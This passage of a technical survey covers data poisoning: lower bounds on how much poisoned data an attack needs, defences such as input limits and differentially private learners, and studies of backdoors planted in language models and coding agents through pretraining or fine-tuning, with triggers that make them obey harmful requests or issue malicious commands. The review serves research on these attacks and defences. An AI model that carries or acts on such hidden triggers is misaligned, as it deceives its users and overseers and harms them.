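| 3% | 22.8 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 63.8 | 59.8 | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| 100% | 67.0 | 65.0 | 29.0 | 27.9 |

Sever removed almost half the damage at 3% but very little at higher rates. Lu and colleagues present clipping as a way an attacker might get past defences, though this weakens the attack. A victim could enforce the same limit by rejecting images with impossible pixel values. This check reduced the damage more than Sever did at all three rates. With the two neural networks, clipping again did better at 10% and 100%, but Sever did slightly better at 3%.

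Another defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data into many parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so an added example can corrupt only one vote. With 0.8% added data and 3,000 parts, it cut the accuracy loss for logistic regression from 8.3 points to 4.2, but lowered accuracy on clean data by 2.4 points. For the convolutional network, it lowered accuracy on clean data from 99.1% to 93.2%, a larger drop than the 2.8 points caused by the attack without any defence.

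### When many models will do

A lower bound for one target model protects a victim only if the attacker insists on that target. Most attackers would accept many models, and the easiest of these to reach may require far fewer added examples than the bound for that one target. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They suggest defining a set of acceptable models and counting the attack as successful if it can reach any of them, but note that checking a large set may be infeasible.

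The simplest way to find a target that needs less added data is to shrink all the weights, which doesn't change any predicted label. For logistic regression on the digits, halving the target lowered the two-class threshold from 115% to 54%. With 3% added data, the attack then lowered accuracy by 44 points instead of 23. With 100%, it lowered accuracy by 79.6 points, more than the 70.9 points lost at the target itself, so missing the target can do more damage than reaching it.

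In the example with 1,000 identical clean points, an attacker may only want the weight to be negative, so that the classifier gets every clean example wrong. A target of −0.0005 meets this goal and takes one added example, with the label −1 and x at about 1,630. The victim can prevent this by limiting the inputs. If the learner rejects any example with x outside the range from −1 to 1, the counts change as follows:

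| Target weight | Additions with any input | Additions with x between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 1 | 72 |
| −0.0005 | 1 | 1,001 |
| −0.1 | 189 | 1,106 |
| −0.5 | 1,119 | 1,651 |
| −1 | 2,629 | 2,723 |
| −2 | 6,341 | 6,341 |

The limit makes little or no difference for large targets, because the best added examples for them are already in or near the allowed range. It matters most for small targets. Reversing the sign takes 1,001 added examples, just enough to outweigh the clean ones, and this number grows with the amount of clean data. Limiting the inputs therefore prevents an attacker from getting by with fewer additions by aiming for tiny weights.

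They do not stop the spammer with the made-up word. The 33 added emails only need a value of about 0.35 for the new feature. Their other features are all zero, though, and a filter's owner might notice 33 emails that each consist of a single unknown word. Adding ordinary text would make them look more natural, but the added words would affect their own weights, and the spammer would have to balance those effects.

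Suya and colleagues also extended their bound to cover all models close to the target. The extended bound is much weaker because it has to allow for the largest penalty any of these models could have. With their general limit on the penalty for a support vector machine, the bound gives no information about targets whose average loss on the clean data is below 1, the loss of a model with all weights at zero. They note that a tighter limit on the penalty would improve the bound.

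### Data that resist every target

A bound that covers every target has to start from the damage instead of the weights. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, prove one for attackers who simply want a high error rate. For a support vector machine, the argument has three steps:

1. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and added data together, so the poisoned model's total is no higher than the clean model's.
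2. If the inputs are limited, the clean model's loss on any added example cannot exceed some maximum.
3. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned model's error rate on the clean data cannot exceed its average loss on them.

Together, these steps give

error rate ≤ clean model's average loss + (m/n) × its largest possible loss on an added example,

where the average loss includes the regulariser's penalty. Rearranging this gives a minimum number of additions for any model with a given error rate. For example, suppose there are 10,000 clean examples, the clean model's average loss is 0.05, and its loss on an allowed example is at most 4. An attacker who wants a 25% error rate needs at least 10,000 × (0.25 − 0.05)/4 = 500 additions, whichever weights they aim for. If the allowed inputs are so extreme that the largest loss is 40, the minimum drops to 50.

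This suggests that data is hard to poison when its classes are far apart and each is tightly clustered, because the clean model then has a low average loss. A narrow range of allowed inputs also helps, because no single addition can then have a large loss.

Suya and colleagues also work out the best attack in a simple case, where each class follows a bell curve along a line and the two curves have the same width. The learner chooses only a threshold and which side of it is positive. The best attack needs only two kinds of example, one at each end of the allowed range, both with the wrong label. It either shifts the threshold or, if enough examples are added, makes the learner swap the two sides. A swap is harder when the classes are far apart, but it does more damage. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, a swap raises the error rate from 2.3% to 97.7%.

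To see whether these properties matter in real data, they ran the strongest known attacks on seven data sets, adding 3% each time. They measured separation along the direction of the clean model's weights, as the distance between the averages of the two classes. The results for support vector machines were:

| Data | Clean error (%) | Increase (points) | Separation ÷ spread within classes | Separation ÷ allowed range |
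|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult income | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Only the data sets with high ratios resisted the attacks. The error rate on clean data was a poor predictor of resistance. The income classifier made many mistakes before the attack but few more after it, while the filtered Enron data had the lowest clean error and the largest increase. The ratios also fit the earlier counts for dogs and fish, where between 15 and 32 additions to 1,800 photographs were enough to cause an error rate of about 10%. Reaching the same error rate on the digits 1 and 7 took additions amounting to between 30% and 42%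 of the training set.

Suya and colleagues acknowledge that seven data sets can show only a correlation. The ratios also do not predict how much the error increases. For the income data, they computed the ratios only on examples that the clean model classified correctly, because the ratios for the whole data set did not match the small increase in error. The results do not prove that the resistant data sets would withstand a better attack than the ones tried.

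A defender might be able to limit the damage by changing these two ratios. When Suya and colleagues filtered outliers from the Enron data, the ratio of separation to allowed range rose from 0.01 to 0.11. But the error rate after poisoning fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%, perhaps because the classes overlapped as much as before.

Suya and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell photographs of trucks from photographs of ships, using features from a neural network. As they trained the network for longer, the features improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error was −0.98. This protection requires a network trained on clean data, so the victim still needs a source of data that the attacker cannot reach.

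## Attacking a learner that adds random noise

The counts in the last two sections assume that a learner always returns the same model from the same data. The topic model was a partial exception, because its result could depend on where training started. A learner can also add randomness on purpose, and the attacker can then only make some models more likely than others. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how much protection this gives.

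Their attacker can alter, add or delete up to k items. The attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise b that the learner will draw. Since the attacker risk R now varies between training runs, the attacker minimises its average over the noise, the expected risk:

J(D) = E[R(θ̂(D, b))].

### Differential privacy

Ma and colleagues studied learners that satisfy differential privacy, a condition designed to protect the people whose records are in a data set. A learner is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one item, and for any set S of models,

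P(the model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the model from D′ is in S).

With ε = 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%, so the trained model reveals little about any one person. According to the US standards agency NIST, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully.

Suppose the courier firm calculates the share of its last 100 deliveries that were late, then adds Laplace noise before publishing it. The noise's probability density falls by a factor of e for every 10 percentage points of distance from zero. Falsifying one record shifts the share by one point before the noise is added. This changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^0.1, so ε is 0.1.

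This works because one delivery can move the share only slightly. In a linear regression with unlimited responses, a single response can move the slope by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide the change. Private learners therefore usually require features and responses to stay within fixed limits.

### The least number of altered items

The protection against poisoning follows from the definition in three steps:

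1. An attacker who alters k items can do so one at a time. Each alteration changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so k alterations change it by a factor of at most e^(kε).
2. If the risk is never negative, its average equals the integral of P(R > a) over all a ≥ 0. The attack can divide each of these probabilities by at most e^(kε), so it can divide the expected risk by at most the same factor.
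3. To cut the expected risk to 1/r of its clean value, the attacker therefore needs e^(kε) ≥ r, or

   k ≥ ln(r)/ε.

To cut the risk tenfold, the attacker must alter at least 24 items at ε = 0.1, but at least 3 at ε = 1. If the risk is never positive, as when it is the negative of the victim's loss, the same argument limits the factor by which the attacker can increase the damage.

The attacker also can't reduce the expected risk to zero, unless it was zero on the clean data. No teaching set exists for such a learner, because no training set makes it return the target every time.

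The guarantee fades quickly as the attacker alters more items:

| Items altered | Lowest possible expected risk at ε = 0.1 (share of clean value) | At ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 37% |
| 3 | 74% | 5% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 24 | 9% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.005% | practically 0 |

Many private learners satisfy only a weaker condition, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the definition. Ma and colleagues also prove a bound for these learners, provided the risk has a maximum, but it stops ruling out an expected risk of zero once the attacker alters enough items. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and an expected risk of half the maximum before the attack, the bound rules out zero only for fewer than 86 altered items.

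### How tight the bound is

For some attacks, the bound gives the exact number of changes needed. Suppose 50 of the 100 deliveries were late, and a depot manager will lose a bonus if the published share is above 60%. Let the risk be 1 if the manager loses the bonus and 0 otherwise, so the expected risk is the probability of losing it, about 18%. Each late delivery that the manager records as punctual divides this probability by e^0.1. Cutting it to a tenth takes 24 false records, which is the minimum given by the bound, so no better bound can hold for every private learner and every risk.

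If the bonus instead requires a published share of 20% or less, the manager starts with a 97.5% chance of losing it. Cutting that chance to a tenth takes 47 false records. The manager has to move most of the distribution past the threshold, and the early false records barely change the chance of success.

### What the protection costs

At ε = 0.1, the noise puts the published share off by 10 percentage points on average, and an attacker must change at least 24 records to cut its expected loss tenfold. At ε = 1, the average error is 1 point, but the attacker may need to change only 3 records.

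A larger data set lets the firm add less noise at the same ε, but the bound then covers a smaller fraction of the records. With 10,000 deliveries, one record moves the share by only 0.01 points, so the firm can keep ε at 0.1 with an average error of 0.1 points. The bound is still 24 records, which is now 0.24% of the data instead of 24%. For a tenfold cut to require falsifying 10% of the records, the average error has to be about 4.3 points, however many records there are.

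Suya and colleagues raise the related objection that the bound applies only to private training, which makes the model less useful. Their own lower bounds apply to ordinary deterministic training.

### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner. One adds a random linear term to the objective before training (objective perturbation), and the other trains as usual, then adds noise to the finished model (output perturbation). The attack uses the gradient method from the spam filter example, but draws new noise in each round before training. On average over the noise, its steps follow the gradient of the expected risk.

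The attacker also has to choose which k items to alter. Generally, the best approach was to let the search alter every item, with a penalty on the changes, and then restart from the clean data, altering only the k items that had moved the most.

In one experiment, the learner was logistic regression with objective perturbation, ε = 0.1 and λ = 10. It trained on 317 points in a disc, with a diagonal line separating the two classes. The attacker had three goals, two of which used a separate evaluation set labelled by a vertical line. The last column of the table, calculated from the bound, gives the fewest further alterations that could produce the drop from the second column to the third.

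| Attacker's goal | Expected risk, 10 points altered | Expected risk, all 317 altered | Fewest further alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss on the evaluation set | −0.60 | −1.79 | 11 |
| Small loss on the evaluation set | 0.49 | 0.32 | 5 |
| Weights close to (2.6, 0) | 3.43 | 1.20 | 11 |

Altering only 10 points had little effect. The effect was much larger when all the points were altered, but still far smaller than the bound allows. The bound allows a cut by a factor of 22,000 with just 100 altered points.

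Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners on two real data sets, altering up to 100 items:

- **Spinal patients.** The data describe 310 orthopaedic patients with six features each, and the learner was logistic regression with ε = 0.1. The attacker wanted it to classify ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. The attack brought the expected loss on the false labels below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both labels equal probability. This is an average over the noise, so individual training runs could still classify some of these patients correctly.
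- **Red wines.** The data describe 1,598 wines, and the learner was ridge regression with ε = 1. The attacker wanted it to predict a high score for one of the worst wines. Altering 100 wines, or 6.3%, lowered the expected risk considerably. The bound gives practically no protection here, since it permits a cut by a factor of e^100.

The attacks worked against both kinds of private learner. In a further test that altered 100 of the 317 points, the attacks became more effective as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

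### Why the attacks fall short of the bound

Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Their attacks may be too weak, or the bound may be too loose because it depends only on the privacy condition, not on how the learner trains.

For output perturbation, the second reason must explain part of the gap when the attacker has a target model. The expected squared distance from the target equals the noise-free model's squared distance from the target plus the variance of the noise. The attacker can't reduce the variance, so the risk can't fall below a fixed positive level however many alterations the attacker makes, whereas the bound falls towards zero.

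Under objective perturbation, the choice of data does affect the variance, and therefore which training set is best. Without noise, logistic regression learns the target weights of (2.6, 0) exactly from the evaluation set. With noise, training on that set gave an expected risk of 2.12. The attack found training data that lowered the expected risk to 1.08, even though the learner would get (2.21, 0.04) from them without noise, missing the target. This is probably because the data make the learner's objective curve more steeply, so the noise moves its minimum less.

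A teacher faces a similar problem when the student makes random reasoning errors. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) therefore aim only for a high probability of an approximately correct result. In their smallest case, the student chooses between two concepts and misjudges one example 10% of the time and another 20% of the time. Either example would teach a perfect reasoner, but this student learns the right concept with probability 0.81 from the easier example, 0.64 from the harder one, and 0.89 from both together.

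### Protecting a single prediction by vote

A victim can also train a private learner many times and use the resulting models' most common prediction. Suppose there are two labels, ε is 0.1 and 90% of the models classify an email as spam. Altering k training items can raise the other label's share from 10% to at most 10% × e^(0.1k). This stays below half for k up to 16, so altering 16 or fewer items cannot change the prediction, provided there are enough training runs to estimate the shares accurately.

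*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) computes tighter guarantees of this kind for neural networks whose training adds noise at every step. It also corrects an earlier analysis by Liu and co-authors, which did not fully account for how an attacker's influence grows as they alter more items. The method still requires training many models, and the noise can make them less accurate.

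The randomness can also come from training each model on a small random sample of the data. If each model trains on 50 items drawn from 10,000, and ten of the 10,000 are altered, only about 5% of the models train on an altered item, too few to overturn a 60–40 vote. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines such sampling with noise in the features and labels. Its guarantees depend on the size of each change as well as the number of altered items, whereas Ma and colleagues' bound is the same for small and large changes.

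### What randomness gains against a targeted attack

Sometimes a learner must be random to have any protection. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sees the training set and one test example, then alters a fraction η of the set to make the learner get that example wrong. If some rule in the learner's class fits the data perfectly, a deterministic learner can keep its error rate to the order of dη, where d is the VC dimension. If no rule does, Hanneke and co-authors showed in 2022 that an attacker can push any deterministic learner's error rate close to 100%, even with a small η.

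For example, suppose the learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts whichever side came up more often. Without an attack, it is wrong half the time. The number of heads is nearly always within 200 of 5,000, so an attacker who can alter 200 tosses (2%) can almost always make the wrong side the majority. The learner then gets nearly every test toss wrong.

A learner that instead takes the majority of 51 randomly chosen tosses does much better. Only about one of the attacker's 200 false tosses ends up in the sample, and it rarely changes the majority. With the attack, the learner is wrong about 61% of the time, 11 points more than without it.

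For a class of m rules, Chornomaz and colleagues use a learner that picks each rule with probability proportional to e^(−t × its error rate on the training set). The choice of t involves a trade-off:

- Altering a fraction η of the data moves each error rate by at most η, so it changes each rule's probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη). A small t therefore limits the attacker's influence.
- The learner's average training error can exceed that of the best rule by up to ln(m)/t, so a small t also makes the learner less accurate.

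Setting t = √(ln(m)/η) balances the two effects, which makes both of order √(η ln m). This learner is also differentially private, with ε = 2t/n. For infinite classes, Chornomaz and colleagues first select a finite set of representative rules. The error beyond that of the best rule is then of order √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no learner can do better in general and that collecting more data does not remove the problem.

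The protection can hold even if the attacker sees the random numbers before altering the data. Suppose an attack can lower the probability of the right answer from 50% to 39%. The learner can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and give the right answer if the number is below that probability. An attacker who sees the number knows whether the attack will work, but the attack still changes the answer only when the number lies between 0.39 and 0.5. This requires that the attacker cannot choose the source of the data or the test example after seeing the number.

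These results show how the error grows with η, but their constants are too large for them to guarantee much in practice. The proven limit on the excess error is 36√(dη) × ln(e/(dη)), which falls below 100% only when dη is less than about four in a million. For a linear spam filter with 57 features and a bias, d is 58, so the limit is informative only if the attacker alters fewer than about one email in 13 million.

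## Neural networks: does the cost grow with the training set?

Training a neural network is random even without the noise that private learners add on purpose. It starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. An attacker still wants a low risk for little effort, but most methods for finding the best attack, or the least effort an attack needs, no longer apply.

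### Where the framework stops working

Mei and Zhu's method replaces the learner's training with an equation that only the learned model satisfies. A neural network's loss, like a topic model's, is not convex, so many models satisfy that equation. Some differ only in the order of the network's internal units, but others make different predictions. Training approaches one or another depending on the starting weights and the order of the data, so the training set D alone does not determine the model θ̂(D).

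According to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), existing attacks simplify the full bilevel problem, for example by treating most of the network as fixed.

There is also no known formula for the smallest teaching set. The thresholds that Lu and colleagues computed for image classifiers are only necessary conditions when the classifier is a neural network. To learn how many examples an attack needs, researchers have to train networks with different amounts of poison and see which attacks succeed. These experiments can't rule out a better attack that needs fewer examples.

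### 250 documents at every size

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. In pretraining, it learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web, where an attacker could plant documents. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text. Under that assumption, the attacker would need to plant more documents as models get larger, because larger models train on more text.

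Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

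The attack was a backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish only when its input contained a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

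These results place the minimum for this attack between 100 and 250 documents as the training text grew about 22-fold. That range rules out a minimum that grew in proportion to the text, or even to its square root (4.7-fold), but not one that grew with its fourth root (2.2-fold). The results therefore support a near-constant minimum but don't establish a strictly constant one.

Model size increased along with the amount of training text, and larger models can learn from fewer examples. This could hide a rise in the number of poisoned examples an attack needs as the clean data grows. The extra runs on the two smaller model sizes separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, but only over a fourfold range of text.

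Souly and colleagues ran a wider test using fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a smaller data set. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo.

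The experiments did not cover complex behaviours or models above 13 billion parameters. They also did not establish whether backdoors from pretraining survive the realistic training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoors did not survive such training in a limited check within the study.

### Replications and disputes

Two fine-tuning studies from 2026 are consistent with the finding, though each varied the clean data only fourfold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that tried to give an AI agent a hidden behaviour. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the attacker wanted a model to reveal its training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of near-verbatim extraction for one model stayed between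 6.48% and 7.51% as the data grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

The number that is enough varies greatly with the behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining text of agents that write computer commands. The attacker wanted the agent to produce a malicious command when it saw a trigger. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompts on which it produced the command at least once. For their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, and a rare string as the trigger, the results were:

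| Poisoned documents | Share of the training text | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| about 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |

The first two rows come from single runs and the last from an average of three. Success was higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. The backdoor in these agents also had to survive several stages of clean training, so the need for more poison may reflect either the harder behaviour or the later training. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model size, so their results cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training set matters. Model size had a strong effect. With ordinary file paths as the trigger and 0.1% poison, success rose from 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at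 4 billion. Results also varied by chance, with three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranging from 24% to 84%.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the number of poisoned examples needed grew with the training set rather than staying fixed. They fine-tuned a model to favour a chosen subject, and 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This attack had no trigger, so the model was supposed to show the preference everywhere, and the clean examples probably counteracted it.

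Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. On their own, these examples had no effect. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task added, the model answered 72% of such prompts in German. The attack still needed about 500 poisoned examples to work with that much clean data.

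### Comparison with the linear calculation

For logistic regression, an attacker needed 33 emails to plant a made-up word, no matter how many clean emails the victim had, because no clean email contained the word. A backdoor trigger is similar if clean text rarely or never contains it, because adding more clean text then provides little or no evidence against the attacker's rule.

Clarke and colleagues explain their own result with a regression that has two features, one for the task and one for the trigger. The poisoned examples contain both, so the learner can attribute the behaviour to either. The regulariser penalises the task's weight less, so the learner mostly attributes the behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, m poisoned examples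 and n clean ones of the same task, the part of the behaviour that carries over to other prompts with the trigger is

1 / (1 + 1,500/m + 1,500/(50 + n)).

For 5,000 poisoned examples, this formula gives 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. For 250 poisoned examples, it never gives more than 14%, however much clean data there is. The attacker needs at least 1,500 poisoned examples to reach 50%. As with the made-up word, the regulariser sets a minimum number of poisoned examples that more clean data cannot raise. However, the formula does not explain why one model learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

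The agreement with the language-model experiments is suggestive, but there are several reasons not to treat it as an explanation. Both calculations keep the regulariser fixed while the summed loss grows with the data, whereas language-model training usually averages the loss over small batches of text. When a linear learner averages its losses, planting the made-up word takes a fixed share of the data, so applying the calculation literally could predict the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found.

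A linear model also has a separate weight for the new word, and training on clean emails never changes it. A neural network processes the trigger with many of the same weights as other text, so clean training can disturb what it has learned about the trigger. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

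The framework considers only the final optimum, but the training process may matter more. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when these were concentrated in fewer batches. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues found that extra clean data began to weaken their attack once the average batch held fewer than one poisoned example. But the largest models of Souly and colleagues saw only about one poisoned document per billion tokens, so nearly every batch must have had none, and the attack still worked.

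Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation for why the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant, based on a network with a single quadratic unit. They calculate how strongly the trigger must alter an input when the attacker poisons a share π of one class. The required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2) for a linear learner and to π^(−1/4) for a network that adapts its features to the data. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the data grow 22-fold, the trigger must become 4.7 times as strong for the linear learner and 2.2 times as strong for the network.

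This shows why backdoors need fewer poisoned examples when the network learns features. But if the trigger has a fixed strength, the attacker still has to poison a fixed share of the data, so the number of poisoned examples grows with the training set. This is because clean inputs in this model vary in the same direction as the trigger, and some of them look like weak versions of it.

### How to tell a fixed count from a fixed share

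The most informative test would use a trigger that already appears in clean text without the attacker's intended response, such as a common word followed by ordinary sentences. Adding clean text would then add counterexamples, and in the linear calculation the number of poisoned examples would have to grow roughly in proportion. If a neural network still needed only a fixed number, the resemblance to the made-up word case would be a coincidence. The result from Draganov and colleagues fits the linear prediction, but it comes from a single setting without a trigger.

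Researchers could also find the smallest sufficient number of poisoned documents for several amounts of text at a fixed model size. Doubling the text should leave that number unchanged if the attack's success depends on the count of poisoned documents, and double it if success depends on their share of the text. Testing more counts between 100 and 250 would reveal any slow growth that existing experiments could have missed.

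### Some targets cost far more than others

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues studied attacks that aim to make an image classifier give one test image a chosen wrong label. The attacker slightly alters 1% of the training images and leaves their labels alone. They attacked 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10, with each of the nine wrong labels as a goal, and trained a network from eight random starting points for each attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded from every starting point, while 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

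To predict which images are hard targets, they trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each image received the right label throughout training. They then selected the 50 most and 50 least reliably classified images in each of the ten classes and ran 72,000 attacks on them. For planes, the success rate was 47.28% on the most reliably classified images and 93.83% on the least.

A larger budget did not close the gap. In a test with ten images of each kind, the success rates were:

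| Training images altered | Most reliably classified targets | Least reliably classified targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | not tested | 70.0% |
| 0.25% | not tested | 97.5% |
| 1% | 63.8% | 100% |
| 2% | 77.5% | not tested |
| 5% | 72.5% | not tested |

Altering 5% of the data worked about as well on the hard targets as altering 0.1% did on the easy ones. An attacker who can choose among targets therefore needs to alter much less data than the average, while one who needs a particular hard target may have to alter much more.

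Part of the gap may come from images that the network misclassifies without any attack. In a later analysis of the same images, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of an image and a wrong label because the clean model already gave the image that label.

They also tested two measures that take the wrong label into account. One is the size of the single training step that would make a clean model give the image that label. The other applies Lu and colleagues' lower bound to the model after that step. Both usually indicated which wrong labels were easier to produce.

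The reliability measure works best at the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, it correlated only weakly with the success of the main attack (−0.14), though more strongly with that of another attack (−0.51). On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the measure did not consistently predict difficulty. For one wrong label, the main attack succeeded on 66% of the most reliably classified images and 25% of the least, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the networks to learn the classes well.
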